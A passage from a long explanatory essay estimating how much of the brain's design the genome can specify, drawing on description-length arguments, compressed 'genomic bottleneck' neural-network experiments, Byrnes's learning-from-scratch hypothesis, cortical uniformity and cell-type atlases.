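Experiments that put one species' nucleus into another species' egg are more informative. When the species are only distantly related, the embryo usually dies early, so the nucleus and the egg evidently have to match, but matching need not require much information. In 2005 researchers in China reported putting carp nuclei into goldfish eggs. The resulting fish had about as many vertebrae as goldfish, which have fewer than carp, so the egg had clearly influenced their anatomy. But choosing one vertebra count from a dozen takes fewer than four bits, and a goldfish genome had built the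 egg. Testing whether the effect is a separate kind of inheritance would require breeding the clones. Carp genes would build the clones' eggs, so if Byrnes is right, their offspring should have about as many vertebrae as carp.

Researchers can follow many generations more easily in bacteria. In 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute put a genome it had synthesised into a cell of a related species. Each division roughly halves what is left of the cell's original contents, so less than a billionth remains after thirty divisions. The descendants made the new genome's proteins and had the characteristics of its species. The genome had replaced the machinery that reads it, as Byrnes's reply requires, once a similar enough cell had started the process. However, a bacterium has no brain or womb, and nobody has run a comparable test between distantly related animals.

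### Short in which language?

The length of a description depends on what the reader already has. The conditional description length of x given y, written K(x | y), is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces x when y is available for free. For the brain's rule of growth, with a cell and a physical world to interpret the DNA, the limit is

K(rule | R) ≤ 6.2 billion bits,

up to a small constant, because the genome is itself a program for producing the rule. A programmer doesn't get a cell for free, so the earlier ceiling applies, except that the second term need only cover the part of R that the genome leaves open:

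K(rule) ≤ K(G) + K(R | G) + a small constant.

As a rough guess, describing the proteins in the egg would take 200,000 bits, or 25 kilobytes. This assumes 20,000 kinds of protein, with five bits for the amount of each, to within a factor of two, and another five for its location in the cell. The fine structure of membranes and the other molecules would add more, but the total would have to be over a hundred times larger to equal even the low budget of 3 megabytes for the brain. The equations of physics would add a few pages.

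Computer scientists have a general result about moving descriptions from one language to another. The invariance theorem states that for any two general-purpose programming languages, A and B, there is a constant c such that

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

for every object x. To prove it, write an interpreter in A, a program that reads B code and carries it out. Attach the shortest B program for x, and the combination is an A program for x. The constant c is roughly the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every object. The same construction works if B is the chemistry of a living cell. The interpreter is then a program that simulates molecules, together with a description of the starting cell.

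The theorem allows c to be large. A language could use a single symbol for the complete works of Shakespeare, but its interpreter would have to contain those works. The genome's length would likewise understate the information needed to specify the brain if chemistry contained a brain design. The main reason to think it doesn't is that the list of physical constants is short.

In practice, simulating every molecule in a growing child would take far too much computation, so an engineer would instead write a program that describes what the parts of the brain do. The theorem doesn't limit the length of that program, because its proof relies on the simulation. FABP7, another of the brain proteins that Myers listed, takes about 100 bytes of DNA to encode. Biologists had to learn by experiment that cells called radial glia make it during brain development, and that another protein, Notch, helps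 control when they do. In a cell, such effects follow from chemistry, but an engineer who had to write them out might need several pages, and would have to do similar work for each protein whose effects matter. The extra length would then grow with the number of proteins instead of staying constant.

Translating a design from DNA into a computer program can also shorten it. The program can leave out the many genes that neurons need to maintain their voltages and move materials along their fibres. Programming languages also provide arithmetic and reliable memory, which cells have to build from proteins. Nobody has translated enough of a brain to know whether the result would be shorter overall, so a practical program could be several times longer than the relevant DNA or much shorter.

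### Whether "encoding" is only a metaphor

Developmental systems theory rejects the picture of genes as a program. Susan Oyama set out its main ideas in the 1980s, and the philosopher Paul Griffiths and others developed them. On this view, an organism inherits resources that include genes, cell structures, nests and the behaviour of parents, and its body forms anew from all of them in each generation. Information about the body arises only as these resources interact. For its proponents, saying that genes "encode" a brain is a metaphor that makes the other causes look like mere raw material. A biologist could just as well hold the genes constant, vary the temperature and say that the temperature carries the information.

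Vecchi and Santos (2023), in *The Multi-Causal Basis of Developmental Potential Construction*, make the related argument that the genome, the organism as it has grown so far and its surroundings each supply part of the organism's potential to develop. They reject the view that the genome contains every possible outcome from the start and that the environment merely triggers one of them. The genome stays much the same throughout life, but the organism and its surroundings keep changing, and the range of possible outcomes changes with them.

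All of that can be true even if the environment supplies little of the brain's design. Vecchi and Santos divide what an organism takes from outside into materials, such as the amino acids it uses to make proteins, and inputs, such as a temperature that affects whether an embryo becomes male or female. In many turtles, warm eggs produce females and cooler eggs produce males. The temperature supplies one bit, and the rest of the information that distinguishes an ovary from a testis must come from elsewhere. Amino acids are indispensable, but turtles and humans use the same twenty, so a brain can depend completely on a resource without getting any of its design from it.

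Developmental systems theorists are right that the mathematics gives genes no special status. K(x | y) is equally well defined with the genome as y, and it then counts the bits that come from everything else. The asymmetry is in how many bits each source can supply. DNA has billions of positions that can vary and that parents copy almost perfectly, whereas the temperature of a womb has a handful of distinguishable values. The theorists are also right that "encoding" is misleading if it suggests a diagram of the brain written in DNA, but the limit on description length requires only that, with the cell and the world held fixed, the genome selects one rule of growth from the alternatives.

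### What a builder would have to supply

A brain needs an enormous amount of information from its environment, but engineers don't have to discover that information to build a learning machine. A robot with two cameras in an ordinary house will receive the regularities that a child's visual system relies on. Much of human culture is available as text and video, and AI developers already train their systems on it.

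Other parts of a child's surroundings are harder to replace. A child's eyes, hands and voice determine what it can learn from, and adults point at things, take turns in conversation and respond to crying. An engineer might have to design substitutes for some of this. Genes largely account for the human body and the adult urge to look after babies, so the full 775 megabytes already covers them. An estimate that counts only the DNA for the learning algorithm would leave them out and could be too low for an engineer's purposes. The genome doesn't specify child-rearing customs, but these vary widely, and children learn to talk and reason in every known society, so no single society's customs can be essential.

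The commenter under Byrnes's essay also suggested that if outside sources supply the missing parts of an incomplete algorithm, a machine might have to be very brain-like to absorb them correctly. Large language models are some evidence against this for grammar, since they learn it from text with a design quite unlike a brain's. However, they are trained on far more words than any child hears. Nobody has similar evidence about what babies learn from their caregivers.

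## What a small genome rules out about neural wiring

### Too many connections to list

A foal can walk within hours of birth, so much of its wiring must be in place before it has had time to learn. The simplest way to inherit wiring would be a list of connections in the DNA, and a very small animal's genome has room for one. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. A table with one bit for every pair, recording whether the first neuron connects to the second, takes 302 × 302 bits, or about 90,000. The worm's genome can hold about 200 million bits, over 2,000 times as many. Zador notes in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring. An inherited list of connections would produce this similarity, but so would precise wiring rules.

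The human genome is far too small to list the brain's connections one by one. Identifying one neuron among 10^11 takes log₂ 10^11, or about 37, bits. Zador counts 10^14 connections, so a list of where each one goes would need 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times what the whole genome can hold. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the cortex alone would need at least 10^15 bits, five to six orders of magnitude too many. The conclusion would hold even if the count were far off. Neurons connect mostly to others nearby, so each target takes fewer bits to specify, but even at one bit per connection the list would be 16,000 times too long.

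The genome is too small to list every neural connection, and it also can't encode most wiring patterns in any other form. Its 6.2 billion bits can distinguish at most 2^(6.2 billion) designs, a vanishingly small fraction of the ways to connect 10^11 neurons, so inherited wiring must be regular enough to have a short description. A short description can still be exact, just as a dozen lines of code can specify every digit of pi, so the genome's small size doesn't show that inherited wiring is imprecise.

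Zador suspects that our small genome is an advantage, because a tight limit may favour general wiring rules over special cases. His evidence that a larger human genome was possible is the marbled lungfish, whose genome is more than 40 times as large as ours. This is weak evidence, because repeated sequences make up most of the lungfish genome. The relevant quantity is the amount of working DNA that natural selection can maintain, and nobody has shown that any animal has 40 times as much of it as humans do.

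### How short rules build large circuits

If every neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours, the result is a grid, and the same rule can build a grid of any size. Giving each neuron one of two colours and allowing connections only between different colours makes the pattern more intricate, and adds only a few words to the rule.

Real neurons can recognise one another by the proteins on their surfaces. Suppose a brain has 1,000 types of neuron, and the genome in effect contains a table of how likely each type is to connect to every other. The table has a million entries. At eight bits per entry, it takes up one megabyte, however many neurons of each type the brain has. It would therefore fit within even the low budget of 3 megabytes for the brain.

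Just a few genes can lay out a map by making the amount of a molecule change gradually from place to place. *Complex computation from developmental priors* (Barabási, Beynon and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of nerve fibres that run from the retina to the superior colliculus, a visual area of the midbrain. Graded amounts of matching molecules guide the fibres to roughly the right places, so that neighbouring points in the eye connect to neighbouring points in the brain. Competition between fibres and spontaneous activity then sharpen the map before the eyes open.

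Repetition saves even more space in the genome, because if the cortex repeats one basic circuit, as Kurzweil supposed, the genome needs to describe that circuit only once. The copies could still differ. *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation* (2014) proposes that the overall geometry stays the same across the cortex while molecules specific to each area guide the last stage of wiring by adding, removing or resizing synapses. Circuits that look alike under a microscope could then work differently, and specifying each difference would take up some of the genome's limited space.

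According to Shuvaev and colleagues, simple rules like these can explain repeated structures, such as the feature detectors of the early visual system, but not specialised knowledge, such as a spider's ability to build a web or a rat's inborn fear of fox odour. They set out to test whether a compact rule could encode a particular skill.

### Squeezing a skill through a small code

Their experiments used artificial neural networks, programs in which simple units pass signals to one another through adjustable numbers called weights, which represent synapses. A large network performs the task, and a much smaller "g-network" (g for genomic) generates its weights. Each unit of the large network has a binary label, loosely like a set of molecular tags that are either present or absent. The g-network takes the labels of two units and returns the weight between them, so running it on every pair generates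 all the large network's weights.

Shuvaev and colleagues wanted the g-network G that minimises

J = E₀(G) + γH(G).

E₀ is the error of the large network before any training of its own. H is the amount of information in G, and γ sets how much accuracy to give up for a smaller code. In practice, the team used the number of adjustable values in the g-network in place of H, fixed that number in advance and minimized the error.

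The first task was to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. The large network had 636,010 weights and reached about 98% accuracy with ordinary training. To find a compact code for it, Shuvaev and colleagues trained the large network briefly, trained the g-network to approximate the resulting weights, put those approximations into the large network and repeated the process. After 500 cycles, a g-network with 1,973 values, 1/322 as many as the large network, could generate a large network that classified 94% of new digits correctly with no further training. Accuracy was 91% with 470-fold compression and 79% with 1,038-fold compression, while guessing would give 10%.

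In a control test, shuffling the generated weights without changing their values reduced accuracy to chance, so the skill depended on which units each weight connected. The shuffled network still learned the task much faster than usual. A compact code may therefore help later learning partly just by supplying weights of suitable sizes.

The team then moved to CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, and to three tasks in which a network learns by trial and error from rewards: the video games BeamRider and SpaceInvaders, and HalfCheetah, in which a simulated animal has to run as fast as it can. SpaceInvaders gave similar results to BeamRider. In the table, the code sizes for BeamRider and HalfCheetah are the number of weights divided by the compression.

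| Task | Weights in the large network | Values in the compact code | Compression | Performance before training | Performance after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 636,010 | 1,973 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| MNIST, smallest code | 636,010 | 613 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,369,738 | 14,958 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| BeamRider | about 3.3 million | about 900 | 3,570-fold | close to the trained score | about double the untrained score |
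| HalfCheetah | 6,092 | about 1,200 | 4.9-fold | close to the trained score | runs, often by tumbling or sliding |

The compression ratios differ by a factor of more than 700, but the codes differ in size by a factor of only about 25. A high ratio partly reflects how many more weights the large network had than its task required. Barabási and colleagues trained a much simpler network, with 7,840 weights, to 93% accuracy on MNIST. The 1,973-value code is only about four times smaller than that network. So we can't use these ratios to estimate how far a brain's wiring would compress, because nobody knows how much of it is redundant.

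Shuvaev and colleagues also calculate that the smallest possible g-network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, because giving each of N neurons a unique label takes log₂ N binary tags, or 37 per neuron for a human brain. The calculation shows that a small code can generate a network of that size, but not that the network would do anything useful. It also leaves out the space in the genome taken up by instructions for giving each neuron its identity as the brain grows.

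### A better start, but no faster learning

On CIFAR-10, the compressed networks started well ahead but then learned no faster. Each followed the same learning curve as a network starting from random weights, only from a later point. The compact code contained some of the results of learning but did not improve the learning procedure.

Whether the code helped with a new task depended on how much the tasks had in common. A network with a code extracted from MNIST learned Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format, somewhat more slowly than one with random weights. Shuvaev and colleagues thought that reading digits was too simple to require general knowledge of images. A code from CIFAR-10 did help with SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. It cut training from about 20 passes through the images to one, as much as copying all the original weights did, even though the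 code was 92 times smaller.

Transferring only part of the network showed that the general knowledge was in the first layer. When only that layer was generated from the code, the network reached 50% accuracy on house numbers after 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 when the team copied the layer's original weights. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights, presumably because those layers were specific to the CIFAR-10 categories.

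Compression also changed how the simulated cheetah moved. Ordinary training often taught it to tumble on its head or slide along on its back, which earned about as much reward as running. Cheetahs that started from the compact code ran normally. When the team increased gravity by 50%, these cheetahs did badly at first but adapted much faster than cheetahs with uncompressed weights, which had to unlearn tumbling or sliding. This fits Zador's suggestion that a tight limit favours general solutions, although a network of 6,092 weights is a very small test of it.

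The size of these codes doesn't show how much training it took to find them, because the method extracted each code from a large network while training that network. For MNIST, each of the 500 cycles used a sixth of the training images, for a total of about 83 passes through the full set, compared with about 20 in ordinary training. For CIFAR-10, the method took 5,000 passes. It also wrote what each large network had learned back into its "genome", which animals can't do. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is biologically unrealistic and resembles Lamarck's theory of evolution, in which offspring inherit what their parents acquired.

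### Finding the rules directly

Barabási and colleagues didn't extract their code from a trained network. They adjusted the wiring rules themselves, using a model in which genes determine which neurons connect:

W = X₁ O X₂ᵀ.

X₁ gives how strongly each sending neuron expresses each gene, and X₂ does the same for the receiving neurons. O gives how strongly each pair of genes promotes or discourages a connection, and W is the resulting table of weights. At every step, the computer built the weights from the rules, measured the error on the task, improved the rules slightly and discarded the weights.

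The first version compressed the weights very little. On the simple network with 7,840 weights, one gene gave nearly 25% accuracy on MNIST and five genes gave over 80%. Nine genes matched the 93% accuracy of ordinary training, but the rules then contained about 90% as many numbers as the weights they replaced. Most of those numbers listed the gene levels of each of the 784 input neurons.

In the second version, a neuron's position determined its gene levels. The team placed the neurons on a grid and gave each gene a centre, with expression falling off around it. Three numbers then described a gene's expression across any number of neurons. This version reached over 80% with less than 2% as many numbers as there were weights, and approached 93% with 10% as many. On a larger network, similar in size to the one that Shuvaev and colleagues used for MNIST, it reached over 80% with about 4,000-fold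 compression, or roughly 160 numbers. Most of the saving came from not specifying each neuron's identity separately, which suggests that a genome can save a great deal of information by letting a cell's location determine what it becomes.

In the random-basis method, which is less biological, the computer learns a small table of numbers and multiplies it by a large table of fixed random ones. On the larger network, this method was about as accurate as the gene-based rules with the same number of learned values. Much of the compression may therefore reflect how little information digit recognition needs, rather than any special power of gene-like rules. But the gene-based rules did better than the random ones on the simple network when the code was very small.

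Barabási and colleagues also selected rules for quick learning. In each test, a network saw one example of each of five unfamiliar handwritten characters, made two rounds of adjustments and then had to recognise new examples. Rules containing a tenth as many numbers as the network had weights gave 90.5% accuracy, slightly better than the 89.5% achieved when the team optimised the starting weights directly. At 1,000-fold compression, accuracy was 83.2%. Shuvaev and colleagues had selected for performance before training, and their networks started out better but learned no faster. Together the two studies suggest that a small code can specify either a skill or the ability to learn one quickly, depending on which of these the rules are selected for.

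Finding a compact code doesn't have to take much extra computing time. Training the larger MNIST network through the rules took 97 seconds on average, compared with 89 seconds for training its weights directly. However, each training step calculated which small changes to the rules would reduce the error, and natural selection works without that calculation.

### Repeated modules and growing brains

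A repeated circuit with small variations also works in a simulated network. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) gave networks a stream of zeros and ones to remember. In the harder of two tasks, the network had to say whether the last n digits contained an odd number of ones, for every n up to a maximum N. The team trained a module of 20 to 80 units for n = 2, then added an identical copy for each larger n. Only the final readouts and the links between modules could differ.

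With 80 units per module and N = 40, there are 38 sets of 6,400 links, so training those links directly means learning about 243,000 numbers. Hamidi and colleagues instead used one small network, with three layers of 16 units, to generate every link from the identities of the two units and the module's place in the chain. The model with generated links did the same tasks, and the small network's size hardly grew as N increased.

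The generated links were also much more regular. Their strengths had an average correlation of 0.67 to 0.90 from one module to the next, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 for links trained directly. A standard method of summarising tables of numbers needed two to six components to reproduce the generated links with 90% fidelity, and 21 to 26 for the directly trained links.

Hamidi and colleagues report that networks with generated links also withstood random damage better when the modules had fewer than 60 units. This result is harder to interpret because they applied damage of the same absolute size to both kinds of network, which would affect stronger links less. Some generators took much longer than others to start learning, depending on their random starting values. Since the readouts kept learning throughout, the study shows that compact rules can provide a structure that supports learning,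 but it doesn't show that they can provide a complete skill at birth.

An animal also has to function while its brain is growing. In *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development*, Fehrman, Morra and Naumann (2026) simulated two growing nervous systems, one modelled on a young fish and the other arranged in a ring. Each had to follow moving stripes or swim towards a light. A compact generator set the strength of each connection from the positions of the two neurons and, in the main experiments, the animal's age. The team found the generators by simulating 200 generations of evolution, without first training a large network.

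Generators that evolved at only the youngest or the oldest age usually failed at other ages. When selection rewarded average performance at just three ages, the generators usually worked throughout growth, including at ages not used in selection. They were less reliable for swimming towards the light. The generators covered only part of what a genome must specify, because Fehrman and colleagues chose when and where each neuron appeared, how the senses were arranged and how quickly each neuron responded.

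Rules based on cell types have also produced working behaviour. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes how Stöckl, Lang and Maass used evolutionary search in 2022 to adjust the probabilities of connection between cell types, much like those in the one-megabyte table above. Their networks used neurons that exchange brief pulses, as real ones do, and could carry out basic computations and control movement without learning. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version of the g-network that also involves chance. It specifies a range of likely values for each weight instead of a single value, and it outperformed the original at high compression, particularly in larger networks.

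### Innate skill or a simple learner

All this is good evidence that a small genome doesn't imply a blank slate. At 32 bits per number, the code that gave 94% on MNIST takes about 8 kilobytes, so 3 megabytes, the low estimate for the brain, could hold several hundred codes of that size. But recognising digits is much easier than building a web or walking on four legs, and nobody has compressed the full range of an animal's inborn behaviour.

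Zador's best evidence for emphasising innate wiring over learning comes from behaviour. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and young mice raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents. He adds that, all else being equal, a species born with 98% of its adult ability will outcompete one that starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. In a changing environment, however, learning can eventually lead to better performance. Zador also accepts that humans spend an unusually long time learning, and that innate circuits often serve as a scaffold for learning.

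Byrnes instead infers a simple learner from the same mismatch. Counting bits can't tell us which view is right, because a learning algorithm is also a short rule for producing a large circuit. One of Zador's examples of a wiring rule is to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. That rule takes one sentence to state but enormous practice to follow, so it is the kind of rule Byrnes has in mind. Zador's clearest cases are burrows, webs and reactions to predators, whereas Byrnes relies on farming and rocketry, so each could be right about a different part of the brain.

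## How the inherited information divides between learning and instinct

The genetic information available to specify the brain, between 3 and 116 megabytes by the earlier estimates, has to encode instincts as well as the learning algorithm. If instincts take up most of it, the algorithm could be much shorter than the total.

### Two subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain by anatomy in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*, an essay last revised in January 2026. He thinks more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, meaning that it is useless to the animal at first and becomes useful only by learning during the animal's lifetime. He calls this part the learning subsystem. The cortex and the striatum, a deeper structure that helps select actions, make up about 80% of the brain, and the cerebellum adds about 10%. The rest is the steering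 subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem at the base of the brain. It works from birth, runs reflexes and sends the learning subsystem the reward signals that train it.

A cortex that learns from scratch could still inherit a lot of information, so the hypothesis alone doesn't show that the learner is compact. The cortex would inherit a learning rule, a layout and various settings, as in Byrnes's comparison with a code repository, and these could be complex. Byrnes says that even 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 patches of cortex would count as learning from scratch, though he doesn't believe the cortex is like that. The low budget would leave at most 60 bytes for each algorithm, which is hardly enough, but the high budget would leave about 2,300.

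In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes compares the contents of the steering subsystem to "business logic", programmers' term for code that carries out specific practical rules, such as which forms a Californian company must attach to its tax return. The subsystem's rules include the muscle pattern for vomiting and the response to undernourishment, which produces hunger, rewards the cortex for finding food, slows growth and dulls pain. Someone building an intelligent machine could leave out nearly all of these rules.

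Such rules often need their own detectors. A dark shape expanding overhead usually means a bird is diving at the mouse, and mice have a brainstem circuit that detects the shape and makes them run. If the visual cortex learns from scratch, evolution couldn't have attached this reflex to it, because each mouse's experience would determine which cortical neurons respond to dark shapes. Byrnes thinks this is why mammals have a second visual system in the brainstem, the superior colliculus. Such innate detectors take up space in the genome that a purely learned visual system wouldn't need.

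Experience changes the steering subsystem too. In mice that keep winning fights, a circuit in the hypothalamus increases aggression. Byrnes compares this to a counter in a computer program, with perhaps one adjustable number, whereas a region that learns from scratch may have millions or more.

The 90% figure is a share of the brain's volume, and the share of genetic information may be quite different. The genome can specify a large sheet of repeated circuitry with little information, but may need much more for a tiny part of the hypothalamus that contains dozens of special-purpose circuits.

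### Does the cortex start out useless?

If Byrnes is right, the cortex can't produce useful behaviour until it has had a chance to learn. He cites a 2023 paper by Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who argue that the cortex doesn't control a baby's eye, face or limb movements at birth and takes over gradually during the first year and beyond. In experiments, rats that lose their cortex to surgery soon after birth still grow up to walk, groom and play, so other regions must be able to produce those behaviours.

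Byrnes acknowledges that this evidence is hard to interpret. Psychologists have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out their tongue, because babies also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music. A three-month-old has been awake for about 4 million seconds, which is plenty of time to learn, and may also have learned some things in the womb.

Byrnes also argues from pattern separation, a feature of brain circuits in which many small neurons each combine a few incoming signals. The human cerebellum has about 50 billion of these neurons, more than half of all the neurons in the brain. Byrnes thinks chance decides which neuron receives which of the nearby signals. The better evidence for this is that the equivalent connections in fruit flies differ between genetically identical individuals. Byrnes doubts that a genome of less than a gigabyte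 could specify so many connections exactly, but this isn't strong evidence of randomness, because a short rule can specify a very large pattern exactly. If the connections are random, regions that receive the combined signals can't use them until they have learned which combinations are informative.

A commenter under the essay argued that this reasoning fails for the cortex. Neighbouring neurons in its input layer carry similar signals, so even random connections between them would preserve much of the order, and the connections to the layers above aren't random anyway. The commenter also pointed to animals whose eyelids experimenters had kept shut. When these animals' eyes first open, neurons in their visual cortex already respond to lines at particular angles, and inputs from the two eyes are already separate. This looks like a useful starting point that didn't come from seeing.

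The cortex could still have learned the circuit before the eyes open. During that time, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina, and Byrnes suggests that the cortex may learn from them. In that case, the genome would supply a source of practice data instead of the finished circuit. If the circuit forms without such practice, the genome must contain a rule for building it, and the cortex doesn't learn entirely from scratch.

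Either way, a builder might not need to copy what evolution put into the cortex. The commenter eventually agreed that a program could start from scratch and end up working much as the cortex does, perhaps after longer training, and doubted that the evolved head start is strictly necessary. Such a head start is part of the information people inherit, but an engineer would have to build it in only if the learner would fail without it.

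### How uniform is the cortex?

Byrnes's case for a compact learner depends more on cortical uniformity, the hypothesis that every part of the cortex runs roughly the same algorithm. Most of the human cortex has six layers of cells, whether it processes sound or plans a journey. Some older parts have only three, but the change from three to six is gradual. Byrnes takes this gradual change as evidence that the regions run one algorithm with different settings, because nobody could turn a program that sorts lists into one that solves logic puzzles through small changes while keeping it useful at every stage.

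Cells can look alike and still do different things, so experiments that change a region's input are more informative. Beginning in the 1980s, Mriganka Sur and colleagues rerouted vision to the auditory cortex in newborn ferrets. They destroyed some of the usual targets of the nerve fibres from the eye and cut off the ear's input to the auditory thalamus, which relays signals to the auditory cortex. Fibres from the eye then grew into the auditory thalamus. In the adult animals, many neurons in the auditory cortex responded to lines at particular angles, and they formed a map like the one in the visual cortex, but less orderly. In a later experiment, the team rewired one side of the brain and trained the ferrets to go to one spout for a light and another for a sound. When the ferrets saw a light only through the rewired side, they went to the spout for lights.

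The auditory cortex evidently has a learning procedure that can handle vision, although the ferrets' sight through the rewired pathway was less sharp than normal. Because hearing and vision both involve finding patterns in sensory signals, the experiments don't show that the areas people use for planning or language work the same way. Some babies recover well from damage to one part of the brain, which is some evidence that those areas do, since other parts must have taken over the damaged part's work.

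Other experiments show that genes mark out the areas of the cortex before the senses have any influence. In 2001 Tomomi Fukuchi-Shimogori and Elizabeth Grove added a second source of the signalling protein FGF8 at the back of the developing cortex in mouse embryos, and some of the mice grew a second copy of the area that maps the whiskers. In mouse embryos without the gene *Gbx2*, the cortex gets no input from the thalamus, yet boundaries still appear between areas with different active genes.

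The areas also contain different kinds of cell. In 2018 Bosiljka Tasic and colleagues compared the visual cortex of mice with a motor area at the opposite end of the cortex. Nearly all types of inhibitory neuron, which reduce the activity of other neurons, were present in both areas, but most types of excitatory neuron were present in only one. Excitatory neurons carry most of the signals that leave an area, so some of these differences may reflect where the signals go. Others could affect how the area learns, but a list of active genes isn't enough to tell which differences do so.

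Byrnes accepts that areas differ and treats the differences as settings and architecture. By a rough calculation, the architecture might need very little space. He cites a 2016 survey that found 180 distinguishable areas in the human cortex. A table of connection strengths from every area to every other has 180 × 180, or 32,400, entries. At one byte each, that is 32 kilobytes, about 1% of the low budget for the brain. A separate learning rule for every area would take much more space, but the ferret experiments are evidence against such separate rules, at least for the senses.

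### The rocket-engineering argument

Byrnes also points out that people can learn rocket engineering and quantum mechanics, though nothing in our ancestors' lives resembled them. He infers that the learning algorithm must rely on broad assumptions, such as that patterns tend to recur, that they are often confined to one place and time, and that things are made of other things. He thinks an algorithm with only a few assumptions like these can't be very complicated.

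Every learner needs some assumptions. Human learning, for example, would fail completely in a world where each sequence of events became less likely to recur once it had happened. The rocket argument is good evidence that our assumptions aren't tied to the problems our ancestors faced, but weaker evidence that there are only a few of them. A statistics package contains hundreds of methods, and engineers use it to design rockets although nobody wrote it for that purpose. The brain's algorithm could likewise be a long list of generally useful methods. People might also adapt specialised abilities to new uses, such as using a talent for judging distances to read a technical drawing.

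Work in AI gives Byrnes's view some support. Engineers have trained networks with much the same design, the transformer, to produce text, images, music and commands for robots. A fairly short program can therefore learn a wide range of skills, so a human-level learner doesn't obviously need a long list of methods. Evolution may still have given the brain a more complicated learning algorithm.

### Counting cell types

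Marblestone thinks that the variety of cells in different parts of the brain shows where the genome's information goes. The maps of cell types mentioned earlier measure this variety by grouping cells according to which genes are active in them. *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (Yao and colleagues, 2023) covers the whole mouse brain and sorts the roughly 4 million cells that passed quality checks into 34 classes, 338 subclasses, 1,201 supertypes and 5,322 clusters. The upper part of the brain, which includes the cortex, had relatively few types of neuron, but these differed greatly from one another. The lower part, which includes the hypothalamus, had many more types.

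An earlier survey by the same institute found just under 400 cell types in the mouse cortex and hippocampus combined, about 7% of the later total for the whole brain. The two studies used different data, so the percentage is only a rough guide. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Marblestone cites another mouse atlas from 2023, by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found a disproportionate number of types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. The human brain seems similar. In 2023, Kimberly Siletti and colleagues sampled more than 3 million cell nuclei from three donors and found 461 clusters, which they split into 3,313 subclusters. Diversity was particularly high in the midbrain and hindbrain.

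Marblestone told Patel that every reward signal would need its own type of cell because, without learning, a neuron can connect to the right partner only if the two cells recognise each other, most likely through proteins on their surfaces. Circuits that evolution wires individually therefore need distinctive cells. The cortex can reuse a few cell types because most of its useful detail comes from changes in its synapses.

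That is a sensible reason to expect more innate wiring where there are more cell types, but the number of types is a poor measure of information because it depends on how finely researchers divide the cells, as the range from 34 to 5,322 shows. The human atlas has fewer subclusters than the mouse atlas has clusters, and nobody takes this to mean that a human brain takes less information to specify than a mouse brain.

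Byrnes argued online that a few thousand neuron types is about what one should expect from roughly 20,000 genes. A sceptic with a background in virology objected that combinations of genes could produce far more types. Byrnes agreed that 30 genetic switches could in principle define about a billion types, but he saw no reason for evolution to do this, because a brain needs each type to do a particular job. He added that if evolution did, researchers would have to understand the 30 switches instead of the billion types.

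The sceptic pointed out that animals do use such combinations. The fruit fly gene *Dscam1* has four places where a cell chooses one of several alternative segments, so it can produce 12 × 48 × 33 × 2, or 38,016, different proteins. Different neurons make different versions, which helps each neuron recognise its own branches and avoid connecting to itself. The sceptic granted that a programmer could probably get the same result with just a rule that no neuron connects to itself, and Byrnes agreed.

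Byrnes argued that side effects limit the number of types. A mutation that usefully makes neurons in the cerebellum more active might also disrupt the striatum and the auditory cortex. Other mutations can correct the damage, but they have side effects of their own. For every type to do its job, the genome must have at least as many independently adjustable features as the brain has requirements. The sceptic replied that proteins routinely do many jobs, and that this makes new functions hard to evolve but doesn't stop existing ones from working. Byrnes conceded that he couldn't confidently rule out tens of thousands of types from the size of the genome, and that the atlases were better evidence of the number.

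Estimates of the information needed to describe cell types and their wiring can differ a thousandfold for the same atlas. Chen's team needed at least three marker genes to identify most of its types. Choosing three genes out of 20,000 takes about 40 bits, so labels for all 5,322 clusters in Yao's atlas would need only 27 kilobytes. But a table with one byte for the connection between every pair of types would take 28 megabytes, about nine times the low budget for the whole brain. Most pairs of types never connect, so the real wiring rules must be much shorter than that table.

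Counting cell types can also leave out information about learning. A 2011 survey found 1,461 proteins on the receiving side of synapses in the human cortex. If they are of typical length, specifying them takes about 350 kilobytes, over ten times as much as the labels. Many of these proteins help determine how synapses change with experience, and neurons throughout the brain use them. A complicated learning rule could therefore take up much of the genome without adding any cell types. Marblestone may well be right that instincts take up most of the brain's share of the genome, but the atlases don't establish the proportion.

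### A thousand lines of code

Marblestone has argued since 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialised training signals, each used to train part of the cortex in something the species needs. A training signal is feedback on how well a learner is doing. Engineers usually give an AI system a simple one, such as how accurately it predicted the next word. Marblestone suspects that the brain's signals differ between areas and switch on at different ages, like a curriculum.

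Patel suggested that this would explain how such a small genome can produce such a capable brain. He said a reward function can be a single line of computer code, so a thousand of them wouldn't take up much space. At 40 characters a line, they would come to 40 kilobytes.

That leaves out the detectors each signal depends on. A line that triggers a flinch when something small and dark scuttles towards the body is short only if another part of the program can already recognise scuttling. Patel raised this problem, and Marblestone agreed that the visual and other sensory systems behind the rewards would need a lot of the genome. In experiments by Shuvaev and colleagues, the compact code that recognised handwritten digits took about 8 kilobytes. A thousand detectors of that size, one for each signal, would take 8 megabytes, which is more than the low budget but well within the high one. Detectors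 can share parts, so the true total could be much smaller.

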